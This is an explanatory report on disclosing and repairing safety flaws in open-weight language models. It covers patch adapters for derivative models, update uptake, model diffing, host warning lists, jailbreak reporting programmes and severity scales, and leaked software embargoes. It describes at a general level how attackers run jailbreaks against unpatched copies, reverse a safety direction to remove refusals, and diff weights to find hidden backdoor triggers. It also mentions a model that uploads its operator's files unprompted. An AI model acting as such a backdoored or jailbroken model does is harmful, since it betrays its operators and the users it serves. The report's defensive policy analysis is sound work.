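Most derivatives have different weights from the original model, which the 50-token patch wasn't designed to handle. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody intends this. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) addresses this problem. Han and Takahashi compare the original, safer model's internal activity on different kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless ones. The average difference gives a "direction", a pattern of numbers associated with safe behaviour. They turn this into a small change to the weights that strengthens the pattern, and apply the same change to many derivatives of that original. The method requires no training, and an operator can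 remove the change later.

The method was tested on public derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The overall score combines refusal of harmful requests, refusal to help with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability. The Llama derivatives scored 4.2 points below the original on average, and the patch recovered about 2.3 of those points, or 55 per cent. On harmful requests alone, the derivatives had lost 4.9 points and the patch added 8.5, which left them safer than the original. The Qwen derivatives had not become less safe on average, but they refused too many harmless questions. The patch recovered 36 per cent of their overall loss, with a sharper trade-off between safety and usefulness.

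Individual models varied widely around these averages. One Llama derivative had lost 14.3 points overall before patching, while another, trained for cybersecurity work, scored 3.7 points higher than the original. A single patch for the whole family will therefore suit some models better than others. Han and Takahashi do not claim that the patch resists attackers who adapt to it or who can change the weights. The patch also restores safeguards in general, so it may do little about a particular jailbreak that also works on the original model.

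Both methods partly meet the first condition for a useful embargo. They can quickly repair some safety problems, and they would give real protection to an operator willing to use them. Neither works nearly as well as the sudo patch, which removed one flaw completely and changed nothing else.

### How far a repair spreads

*Spanner* (2026) counted 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026, including 441,895 for generating text. Many are derivatives of other models. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that found 151,448 models based on Qwen alone, and 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of 2026. If Alibaba corrects a Qwen model, the maker of each derivative has to rebuild it from the corrected weights or find a compatible add-on. Zingg and colleagues warn that an update may not apply to a model that a user has altered, or may break the user's setup.

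Derivatives also account for a large share of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 per cent of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16 per cent to models given further general training, and 4 per cent to compressed copies. Models with two or more rounds of changes received 7 per cent. Users of derivatives may never have visited the original developer's page, where a warning would appear.

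Warnings can easily get lost when a model is adapted into new ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that model cards get shorter from the parent model to the models derived from it, and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also tend to become more permissive, so a licence term requiring users to install updates might disappear too.

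It is less clear how often derivatives inherit a serious flaw. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that carried a vulnerability flag. It found that only 136 had served as the base for other models, with 419 derivatives in total. Of the flagged models, 3,765 named a parent, and only 57 of those parents were also flagged. A flaw in a popular base such as Qwen could affect far more models because it has so many derivatives.

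Warning the makers of derivative models requires finding them first, and uploaders don't always say which model they started from. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method for working out from the weights alone which model came from which. In three complete families of compressed models, the method identified every original and got the direction of all 37 parent-child links right when it could use all the available comparison models. When someone has merged two descendants of the same original, the method can usually establish that the merged model descends from the original rather than the reverse, but the test did not cover identifying the two models that were merged. The method could produce a list of affected models, but only those whose weights the searcher can get.

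Developers do have one weak way to patch an open-weight model after release, which is to replace the weights stored under its name on Hugging Face. A program that requests the model by name, rather than by exact version, gets the new weights the next time it downloads them. But good engineering practice is to "pin" the model by specifying an exact version, which prevents such updates. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists failure to pin as a defect because the program's behaviour could otherwise change without warning. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts fixed versions as a strength of open-weight models because they let other researchers repeat an experiment. Careful users are therefore the least likely to receive a silent fix, although they may also be the most likely to read an announcement.

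The repository itself can be out of date. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) looks at developers who keep their code on GitHub and their weights on Hugging Face. One Arabic language model's Hugging Face page appeared in February 2020, but the weights there were not updated until July. Anyone who downloaded them before then could have unknowingly missed corrections. Many models also lack proper version numbers, so a user who hears about a fix may not be able to tell whether they already have it.

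Nobody seems to have measured what share of a model's users move to a corrected checkpoint, or how long they take. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It followed open-source projects on GitHub that use downloaded models, comparing each release of a project with the next. Across 2,814 pairs of releases, the models had changed in 14.4 per cent and the ordinary software libraries in 38.1 per cent. Projects mostly add new models and keep the old ones. Of the 1,426 changes to models, 1,263 were additions, 119 were removals and only 44 were replacements of one model with another.

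Those figures probably understate how often projects get new weights, because Banyongrakkul and colleagues tracked model names, not versions. A project that received a corrected file under the same name would appear unchanged. The projects sampled were also fairly mature, and the model they added most often was BERT, an old model for analysing text, so the results may not apply to a company running a recent chatbot.

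Download figures are an even less direct measure of use. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, and more than 750 million for the smaller Qwen2.5 models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also relies mainly on downloads and derivatives, and notes that American models in particular stay relatively popular long after release. So people keep downloading old models, but an automated system may download the same file thousands of times, and a single download can serve a million customers. Hugging Face could publish separate counts for each version of a file, which would show how quickly new downloads shift to a corrected version but would miss the copies already on people's machines.

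Better uptake would mainly help with flaws that harm the operator, such as a hidden trigger phrase. Zingg and colleagues point out that an honest company that updates its copy does not protect people harmed through jailbreaks, because the attacker needs only one old copy. For that kind of misuse, open-weight models would fail the second condition even if 99 per cent of users updated.

### What the new weights reveal

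The fifth condition, that publishing a fix helps defenders more than attackers, depends on how much the fix reveals. Attackers can subtract one checkpoint from another as easily as they can compare two versions of a program, but the result is a list of up to billions of small numbers. Zingg and colleagues note that there is no clear link between a model's weights and its behaviour, so attackers can learn very little from the list alone about what the developer fixed.

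Researchers call this comparison model diffing and are developing ways to learn more from it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens it to the tools programmers use to review changes in code, and cites earlier work that used it to study models with deliberately planted bad behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a fairly simple version, in which the researcher gives both models the same text and compares the scores each assigns to every possible next word or part of a word. Small shifts in these scores can show what the fine-tuning was for, even when the text is unrelated to that purpose.

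*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a method in which a script condenses the change in a model's weights into a single page, and a language model checks the page for signs of a backdoor. The method doesn't run any text through the models being compared. One row of an example page shows that where the model is about to write "test", the update raises the score of "invalid". Such a row would be useful to an attacker because it connects a situation with a change in behaviour. But the model in the example has only 270 million weights, and the script works only if the update leaves the model's table of output words unchanged.

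Some comparisons don't need the weights. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the answers of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a hosted Google model, and found differences that Google had not documented. For example, 0.7 per cent of the stable version's answers contained a table, compared with 13.9 per cent of the preview's.

This research does not show that attackers can already read safety fixes the way they read software patches. Much of it looks at models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, so there is one main change to find. A developer's new checkpoint usually combines many changes, and a repair could be hard to pick out. There appears to be no public case of someone recovering an unknown jailbreak by comparing two checkpoints.

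With less effort, attackers can also run a large collection of known jailbreaks against both versions and see which ones have stopped working. Those jailbreaks still work on the old checkpoint, which attackers can keep. But attackers learn little that they needed from this, since Chang and colleagues found that familiar methods worked on every model they tested.

Add-ons are easier to read than new checkpoints because they contain only the repair. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that their patch could be misused. Much of the earlier research on directions like theirs used them to remove refusals, and someone who has the patch could apply it in reverse. Publishing it probably adds little danger, though, because anyone can calculate a similar direction from the original model, whose weights are already public.

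Comparing the old and new weights could do the most damage when the flaw is a hidden trigger phrase. If someone can work out the phrase from the new weights, it is at risk as soon as the developer uploads them, even if the release notes don't mention it. Openwall already treats a software flaw as public once the fix is in a public repository, and developers should probably treat flaws in weights the same way. They would do better to give large operators a filter for the phrase first, and upload the corrected checkpoint once those filters are running.

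## Warning the companies that host a model before a flaw is published

A developer can give large operators a filter in advance only if it knows who they are. Linux distributors have Openwall's private list for this purpose, but no open-weight model appears to have an equivalent. Starting one shouldn't be hard, because companies that sell access to a model have to advertise it.

### Who runs open-weight models for other people

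Some customers get open-weight models from the big cloud platforms, such as Amazon's and Microsoft's. Others use inference companies, such as Together AI and Fireworks, whose main business is running models. Routing services, such as OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, pass a customer's request to one of several hosts. Repositories, chiefly Hugging Face, distribute the model files that the hosts start from.

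*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) counted 200 systems for running models: 51 managed platforms, 28 routers or aggregators, and 121 libraries for people who run models themselves. Fewer hosts offer any one model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied the 29 providers listed by AI Ping, a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes requests to them, in the last quarter of 2025. It found that 23 offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1, and 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Openwall manages to keep secrets among about the same number of members.

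AI Ping doesn't cover every host, and including American companies would make the list longer. But in the sample, five of the 16 model families that Li and colleagues compare received 87.4 per cent of the requests to those families. If that holds elsewhere, contact lists for five families would cover most hosted use.

Two hosts may sell different versions of a model under the same name. Li and colleagues note that hosts choose their own compression, maximum input length and safety filters. A jailbreak that works at one host may therefore fail at another, and each host would have to test a fix on its own version.

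### What a host can do within days

| Who | New checkpoint | Filter | Suspension | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platforms and inference companies | Can install it for standard models, but customised ones need rebuilding | Can check everything that passes through their servers | Can stop serving the model | Can write to customers |
| Routing services | Can send requests only to hosts that have installed it | Can check requests before passing them on | Can remove the model or an unfixed host from their list | Can write to customers |
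| Repositories | Can offer it for download once the developer uploads it | Cannot see how people use the model | Can stop new downloads | Can put a notice on the model's page |

If the developer supplies a finished checkpoint or filter, a host only has to install and test it. A few days is a reasonable guess for how long that would take, but there seems to be no recorded case of many hosts fixing the same open-weight model at once to check the guess against.

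Swapping the checkpoint does not fix every customer's model, because many customers use their own versions. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports Fireworks' statement that more than 95 per cent of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. If Fireworks replaced the standard model, most of its traffic would still run on the old weights. The customer, or Fireworks on the customer's behalf, would have to repeat the specialisation on the corrected model and check that the result still worked.

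Old versions also stay in use. In the AI Ping data, customers were still sending requests to Qwen2.5-72B after Alibaba had released newer Qwen models. Li and colleagues suggest that companies treat a version that has passed their tests as a stable baseline and see little reason to switch. A developer that fixes only its latest model would leave these customers with the flaw.

A filter avoids both problems because it checks the text going in and out, regardless of the model's weights. For most flaws, it is probably the best thing to send hosts first. Suspending a model is even quicker and needs no help from the developer, but it cuts off every customer with a legitimate use. Suspension makes the most sense as a short-term measure for a serious flaw that has no filter.

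Hosts can also help determine whether attackers already know about a flaw. Unlike the developer, a host that keeps records of requests can search them for the jailbreak or trigger phrase. If it finds a match, there is little reason to keep the flaw secret any longer.

### How much of the use is hosted

There are good figures for some hosts' traffic, but apparently none for the hosted share of all open-weight use. Together AI says that its traffic grew from about 30 billion to more than 400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month in nine months. Fireworks reports more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Constellation Research reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from about 11 per cent in April 2026 to 62 per cent on 22 August. The Vercel figure compares open-weight models with closed ones among that gateway's customers, so it doesn't show how many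 other people run the models themselves.

*The Misunderstood Small Model Market* makes the same point about OpenRouter's data, which cover only the models OpenRouter offers through its own service. The data don't include any use of small models that people run on a laptop.

Large models need much more memory, and *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) describes limited memory on graphics processors as a key barrier to running capable models in-house. Some organisations do it anyway to keep their data private or to avoid depending on a supplier's prices. *Thomson* (2026) describes one whose own system handled more than 40 million requests and 370 billion tokens between April and August 2026. Running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, cost it 19.7 per cent less than buying access from a host. By comparison, Fireworks processes 370 billion tokens in less than a quarter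 of an hour.

Hosts may well account for most use of the largest models when use is measured in tokens. Their share of the people or organisations using models could be much lower, since one busy coding agent can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting to a small model at home. The number of people or organisations is often the better measure for counting potential victims.

### What remains exposed after hosts apply a fix

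A simple formula shows how much a warning to hosts can achieve. Let *h* be the hosted share of use, *c* the part of hosted use whose provider applies the fix, and *a* the part of self-run use that updates. The share of use that remains exposed is

*E* = *h*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

If 70 per cent of use is hosted, providers fix 90 per cent of that, and 20 per cent of self-run use is updated, then 31 per cent of all use is still exposed. Hosted use accounts for 7 points of this (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07) and self-run use for 24 (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24). The three starting values are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

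A low value for *a* is at least plausible. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that projects rarely replace one model with another. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a survey of 1,494 developers in which maintenance and updates were among the most common difficulties with open models. Ordinary software isn't much better. The Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) found that 20 per cent of organisations had no specific process for responding to published vulnerabilities.

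Self-run copies account for less than a third of use in the example but more than three-quarters of the remaining exposure. Fixing the last tenth of hosted use would cut the total from 0.31 to 0.24, and doubling the self-run update rate to 40 per cent would cut it to 0.25. The gains are almost the same, but the first requires action by a few companies rather than a change of habits among a great many operators.

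The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 30 per cent of use were hosted, 59 per cent of use would remain exposed. If all hosts had customers like Fireworks' and the only repair were a new standard checkpoint, *c* could be as low as 0.05 until customers rebuilt their models, and about 90 per cent would remain exposed. This is another reason to send a filter.

The formula also gives the benefit of early warning. If hosts first heard of the flaw on publication day, no hosted use would be protected until they installed the fix, and exposure in the example would start at 0.94 instead of 0.31. The difference is *h* × *c*, or 0.63, for each day the hosts needed. If they needed three days, three days' notice would prevent the equivalent of just under two days with every user exposed. A month's notice would prevent no more than that, and self-run operators would spend the month unaware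 of a problem they might have been able to contain themselves.

### Why the average does not help against misuse

The average is the right measure when operators are the victims. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page to hijack AI agents can't choose which copy of the model reads them. A drop from 0.94 to 0.31 would remove two-thirds of the exposed use. The harm might not fall by as much, because an agent with access to a company's files can do more damage than a chatbot, but it would be a large improvement.

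A person who wants harmful help chooses which copy of the model to use. Suppose 23 companies host a model and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of applying the fix. The chance that all 23 apply it is 0.9^23, or about 9 per cent, so this person can probably find an unfixed host by trying a few. Even if every host applied the fix, the downloaded copies would remain, so it makes little difference to this person whether exposure is 31 per cent or 3 per cent.

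Hosts can still make misuse less convenient. A novice without expensive hardware probably needs a host to use the largest models, and a host that notices repeated attempts at misuse can close the account. The novice could then rent a machine by the hour or settle for a smaller model, but some people will give up. This modest benefit would rarely justify withholding the flaw from other operators for long.

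### Where someone can report a flaw today

Someone who finds a flaw in a model with two dozen hosts has no single place to report it, and even the developer may not accept a report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper of the research non-profit MATS emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, and got only an automated reply.

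In October 2025 Google launched a programme that pays up to $20,000 for reports of security flaws in its AI products, but it excluded jailbreaks. "We don't believe a Vulnerability Reward Program is the right format," it explained in a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The programme is mainly for reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse. Google wants people to report jailbreaks through its products' feedback features, which can record the model and the context. It also argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

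Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this last point, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback features. They received no acknowledgement after using the thumbs-down button, and the form for legal complaints carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Neither had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked, rather than just report one bad answer.

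Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 suggests that Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right about hosted models, at least for a narrow jailbreak. Google's position is stronger for open-weight models, where so many familiar methods already work that paying for one more jailbreak would achieve very little. But Google's alternative doesn't suit open-weight models. Someone who runs Google's Gemma on their own computer, or through another company, is not using a Google product and so doesn't have Google's feedback button.

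FLARE-AI, the reporting tool built by Longpre and colleagues, comes closest to a single place to report. The reporter fills in one form and chooses recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. If the report names a particular model, the tool automatically adds the relevant developer and coordinators. The tool doesn't store reports centrally, and the reporter can download the report and send it privately. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the version released in July 2026 sends vulnerability reports straight into CERT/CC's process, so a neutral body with decades of experience can take over.

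The survey that Longpre and colleagues did before building the tool shows why it is needed. Of 12 existing reporting systems, eight coordinated with other organisations in some way, but there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Anyone reporting a flaw had to notify everyone separately. Hugging Face helped to develop FLARE-AI and is well placed to warn people who download models. But Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning or through services built on a model, which are the flaws that hosts and makers of derivatives most need to hear about.

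### Channels that already share flaws among companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a private information-sharing channel for some of the largest developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share three kinds of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and dangerous capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their own defences.

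The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have used the channel to exchange vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their systems. It gives no numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of the agreement's use unclear, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much members share.

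The Forum is only partly useful for warning hosts. Its members Amazon, Google and Microsoft run three of the largest cloud platforms, and could probably use a shared jailbreak to improve filters on the models they host. But the members do not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Mistral, or specialist hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI, and warning non-members is not among the listed uses. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, beginning with other leading AI developers, so hosts that don't train leading models would have to wait.

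Mozilla's 0DIN buys reports of jailbreaks and other flaws in many companies' models. Its *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones. Paying customers get early access to the reports that developers are using to make repairs, and 0DIN advertises this lead as "hundreds of days". A host like Fireworks could presumably subscribe, which would give it one of the few existing ways to learn of a jailbreak before the public does.

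0DIN sells early warning, whereas Openwall gives it to distributors that have shown they can ship fixes quickly. Customers of a host that can't afford a subscription are just as exposed. 0DIN's delay before publication is also far longer than Openwall or CERT/CC normally allows. The developer of a closed model can use that time to repair every copy, but hosts of an open-weight model could finish their fixes in the first few days. For most of the remaining months, the delay would only keep operators who run their own copies uninformed.

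### How serious is a jailbreak of an open-weight model?

A host that receives many reports needs to know which ones to deal with first. Until recently, each developer graded jailbreaks by its own rules, which were often unpublished. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic drafted a common scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below.

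Anthropic calculates the level from four scores. Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, and breadth measures how many kinds of attack it helps with. The other two measure how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily an attacker could find it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero whatever the other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is possible soon, but they can't lower it.

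Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner already detects it.

Once people can download a model and remove its safeguards, the model counts as an existing tool under this rule. A later jailbreak of that model adds little to what attackers can already do, so the jailbreak scores low even if the model is dangerous. Open-weight models also lower the scores of jailbreaks in closed models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor partly because weaker models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws.

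That is a sensible way to order a queue of reports, since there is no point in rushing to block an ability that everyone already has. A new open-weight model with abilities that no other public model has would be an exception. A broad jailbreak found in its first days could score very high, and the assessors might raise the level further because downloaded copies cannot be patched. Hosts would then have good reason to act within hours. However, the scale measures only how much a jailbreak helps someone carry out cyberattacks, so hosts could not use it to rate a model that uploads its operator's files unprompted.

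A jailbreak's score also depends on how easily an attacker could find it, which is rated zero if a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak confidential. Telling 24 hosts makes it somewhat easier to find, so the warning could make the jailbreak more serious.

Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the terms, which let anyone submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same flaw. The programme accepts only jailbreaks of Fable 5, so it can't be used to report flaws in open-weight models. But someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both Fable 5 and Qwen may tell Alibaba and the companies that host Qwen. Developers of open-weight models could easily copy the terms.

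### A clearinghouse that includes hosts

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports all year, verify submitters' identities, and grade the reports on a standard scale with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all affected labs and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a repair. Afterwards it would help the reporter publish, pay a reward from a fund the labs contribute to, and release figures on how long each model took to fix.

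Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both would benefit from better terms for people who report flaws. Still, the proposal closely follows a system that has long worked for software, and it would clearly be better than sending an email and getting no answer.

To work for open-weight models, the clearinghouse would have to notify hosts as well as labs, so somebody would need to keep a list of the companies that serve each major model. The embargo would need a fixed end date, because the copies will never all be repaired. The figures on repair times should cover each host separately. Openwall can ask distributors for a year's record of prompt fixes because such a record exists, and publishing repair times would gradually create one for hosts.

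Hosts don't always need to know what the flaw is. A developer could send them a filter, a corrected checkpoint and harmless test prompts, then explain the flaw on publication day. This would limit the damage if somebody at a host leaked the message. It wouldn't work for every flaw, since a filter that blocks one trigger phrase reveals the phrase. Some hosts will also refuse to install software they can't examine.

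### Confidentiality terms that stop people warning others

AI companies often ask people to sign confidentiality agreements that, unlike an embargo, have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may not disclose a jailbreak without consent, even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's terms for a similar programme state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." It is unclear whether a participant may tell a second developer that its model has the same flaw.

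Confidentiality agreements matter more for open-weight models, because the people who can act on a warning are spread over many companies. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a closed model and also tries it on Qwen could be barred from warning any Qwen host. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the harmful answers and full prompts secret, while allowing reports to governments and other affected labs. An agreement for open-weight models should also allow reports to hosts.

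Anthropic had to loosen one such agreement in May 2026. The month before, it had given about 50 large organisations access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing so that they could find flaws in their own software, but the original terms made it hard for them to share what they found. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explains that JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and that smaller banks using the same software depended on it for warnings. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). These flaws were in software rather than in models, but a small host left off a warning list would be in the same position as the small banks.

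### Competition among hosts

Companies that host the same open-weight model sell much the same product, so they compete on price and speed. A host that promptly installs a filter may lose business to one that doesn't, because the filter adds costs and causes false alarms.

Routing can make this worse. Li and colleagues calculated that choosing among suitable hosts cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8 per cent compared with buying from the official source, and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90 per cent. A router that chooses hosts only by price and speed would move requests from hosts with the filter to hosts without it. Even if nine in ten hosts installed the fix, they might handle much less than 90 per cent of the traffic.

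Routers could also solve the problem by requiring hosts to apply the fix to stay on their list. They already measure hosts' speed, and they could check for the fix with test prompts. If a few large routers did this, it might raise *c* more than any agreement among the hosts would.

Companies that host open-weight models may have little money to spare, however. In June 2026 these models accounted for 29 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but less than 4 per cent of customers' spending, according to Constellation Research. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A small host with thin margins is unlikely to do the same, and may need several days' notice because nobody reads its security inbox at weekends.

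Developers also compete with hosts. DeepSeek sells access to its own models, so it would gain customers if it repaired its own service first and told other hosts later. A neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC could warn all hosts at once. Hosts would be legally safer deciding separately whether to suspend a model, because rivals that agree to stop selling a product may have to justify the agreement to competition authorities. Even sharing information required the Frontier Model Forum to make special legal arrangements to comply with competition law.

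### Trust across borders

Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese, but the channels for reporting flaws are largely American. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 41 per cent of its downloads over the past year to Chinese models. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American companies, and CERT/CC is at an American university. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and none of the seven AI developers they list is from China.

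Alibaba might not trust a clearinghouse that informed the US government at the same time as the developer, because the report could contain a working attack on its model. American developers also have reason to be nervous. The order that took Fable 5 offline came after the government learned of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. The Frontier Model Forum's paper warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or legal liability.

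When the developer itself might be responsible for the flaw, as with Qwen's upload attempt, a coordinator could warn the hosts first and the developer a day or two later. Hosts can act without the developer, which Linux distributors rarely need to do. An American company that runs Qwen on its own servers, for example, can filter the model's output or suspend it without asking Alibaba. Alibaba would probably resent being told later, and a coordinator that did this often would soon find Chinese developers unwilling to cooperate. Coordinators should reserve this approach for cases with real evidence that the developer planted the flaw.

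## How embargoes leak, for software and for model weights

Every host or coordinator added to a warning list is another possible source of a leak. The fourth condition for a useful embargo is that the secret holds until the agreed date, and in ordinary software it usually does. Openwall's records for 2026 include a nearly 12-day embargo on a flaw in OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services. It ended less than two minutes after the planned time. Another embargo, on several flaws in the Linux security module AppArmor, ran slightly past the 14-day limit because the people involved were waiting for the patches to appear in the kernel's public code.

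Failed embargoes are a better guide to what could go wrong with open-weight models. The table lists five software flaws and three sets of model weights.

| Secret | Planned publication | Became public | Days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 9 April 2014 | 7 April 2014 | 2 |
| KRACK | 16 October 2017 | 16 October 2017 | 0, but one fix was public 47 days early |
| Meltdown and Spectre | 9 January 2018 | 3 January 2018 | 6 |
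| Copy Fail | No date agreed with distributors | 29 April 2026 | Distributors had no notice to lose |
| Dirty Frag | 12 May 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 5 |
| LLaMA weights | Never | 3 March 2023 | No end date |
| Mistral's "Miqu" weights | Never | 28 January 2024 | No end date |
| Llama 3.1 405B weights | 23 July 2024 | 22 July 2024 | 1 |

No member of a private list is known to have broken an embargo in the five software cases. Outsiders read a public fix, found the flaw independently, or were never warned. However, if a member had quietly sold a report to attackers, histories like these would probably not show it.

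### Fixes that give the flaw away

In late April 2026 the independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim found two Linux kernel flaws that together let an ordinary user of most Linux systems become root. Kim called the pair Dirty Frag. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) dates Kim's private reports to the kernel security team to 29 and 30 April. Kim also sent proposed patches to netdev, the public mailing list where developers review changes to the kernel's networking code. The embargo kept the attack code and the explanation of the danger private, but anyone could read the patches.

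Writing for the security company Reconix, Laovakul and Pawanawiwat (2026) reconstructed the timetable in *Dirty Frag* from Kim's write-up and the public archives. They report that netdev messages named the faulty functions and described the missing safety step a week before the distributors were told. Kim wrote to the distributors' private list on 7 May and agreed to keep quiet until 12 May. The forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* (f33dm3bits, 2026) quotes a clause from Kim's timeline under which Kim would publish everything if a third party published an attack during the embargo.

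Within hours, a third party had worked out the attack from a change to the kernel's code and put it on GitHub. Trevor, a developer who uses the name _SiCk, read the change after seeing a security researcher remark publicly that it resembled Copy Fail, a flaw that had come out the week before. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026), a message to Openwall's public mailing list, Trevor denied having contact with anyone inside the embargo or knowing about the 12 May date. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," Trevor told iTnews for *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, adding that no AI was involved.

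The distributors then asked Kim to publish the full account. Kim warned in *Dirty Frag* that no distribution had a patch. One of the two flaws had no fix even in the main kernel. Administrators could disable the faulty modules, but that broke encrypted network tunnels on some machines and a distributed file system on others. On 8 May, Microsoft reported limited attacks that may have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026).

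The leak also seems to have sped up the fix. Debian users in the forum thread could install a kernel with patches for both flaws on 9 May, three days before the embargo would have ended. They went about two days without a patch while the attack was public, and users of slower distributions waited longer.

Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, quotes Kim as explaining that one of the patches accidentally opened another route to root, for an estimated nine days. The leak did not cause that mistake, since the patch dates from 5 May.

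Public code also revealed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors from Intel and other makers that let one program read another's data. Jann Horn of Google reported them to chip makers on 1 June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish the flaws on 9 January 2018. To protect against Meltdown, Linux developers had to make a large change to how the kernel handles memory. They made it quickly and in public, with little explanation. On 26 December, an AMD engineer wrote in a proposed patch that AMD's processors were immune to the kind of attack the change guarded against, which gave readers a good idea of where to look. The Register published an outline on 2 January, and Google and the other finders released the details the next day.

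Many companies had kept that secret for seven months, so a long embargo could work in 2017. But several organisations that needed to prepare had not been told. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did, and its first advice was to replace the processor. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, had been told and was preparing its fixes for 9 January, but the details came out before then, so its users had to wait for the fixes.

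KRACK, a flaw in the standard that encrypts Wi-Fi connections, could have leaked the same way. Mathy Vanhoef of KU Leuven told the OpenBSD operating system project about it in July 2017. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected to withholding a finished patch for weeks, and Vanhoef allowed the project to release it without explaining what it fixed, which it did on 30 August. By then CERT/CC had begun warning a much larger group of suppliers, who kept the flaw secret until 16 October. Nobody is known to have worked out the flaw from OpenBSD's patch, but Vanhoef later said that allowing the early release was a mistake and that OpenBSD would be told about flaws closer to the end of future embargoes.

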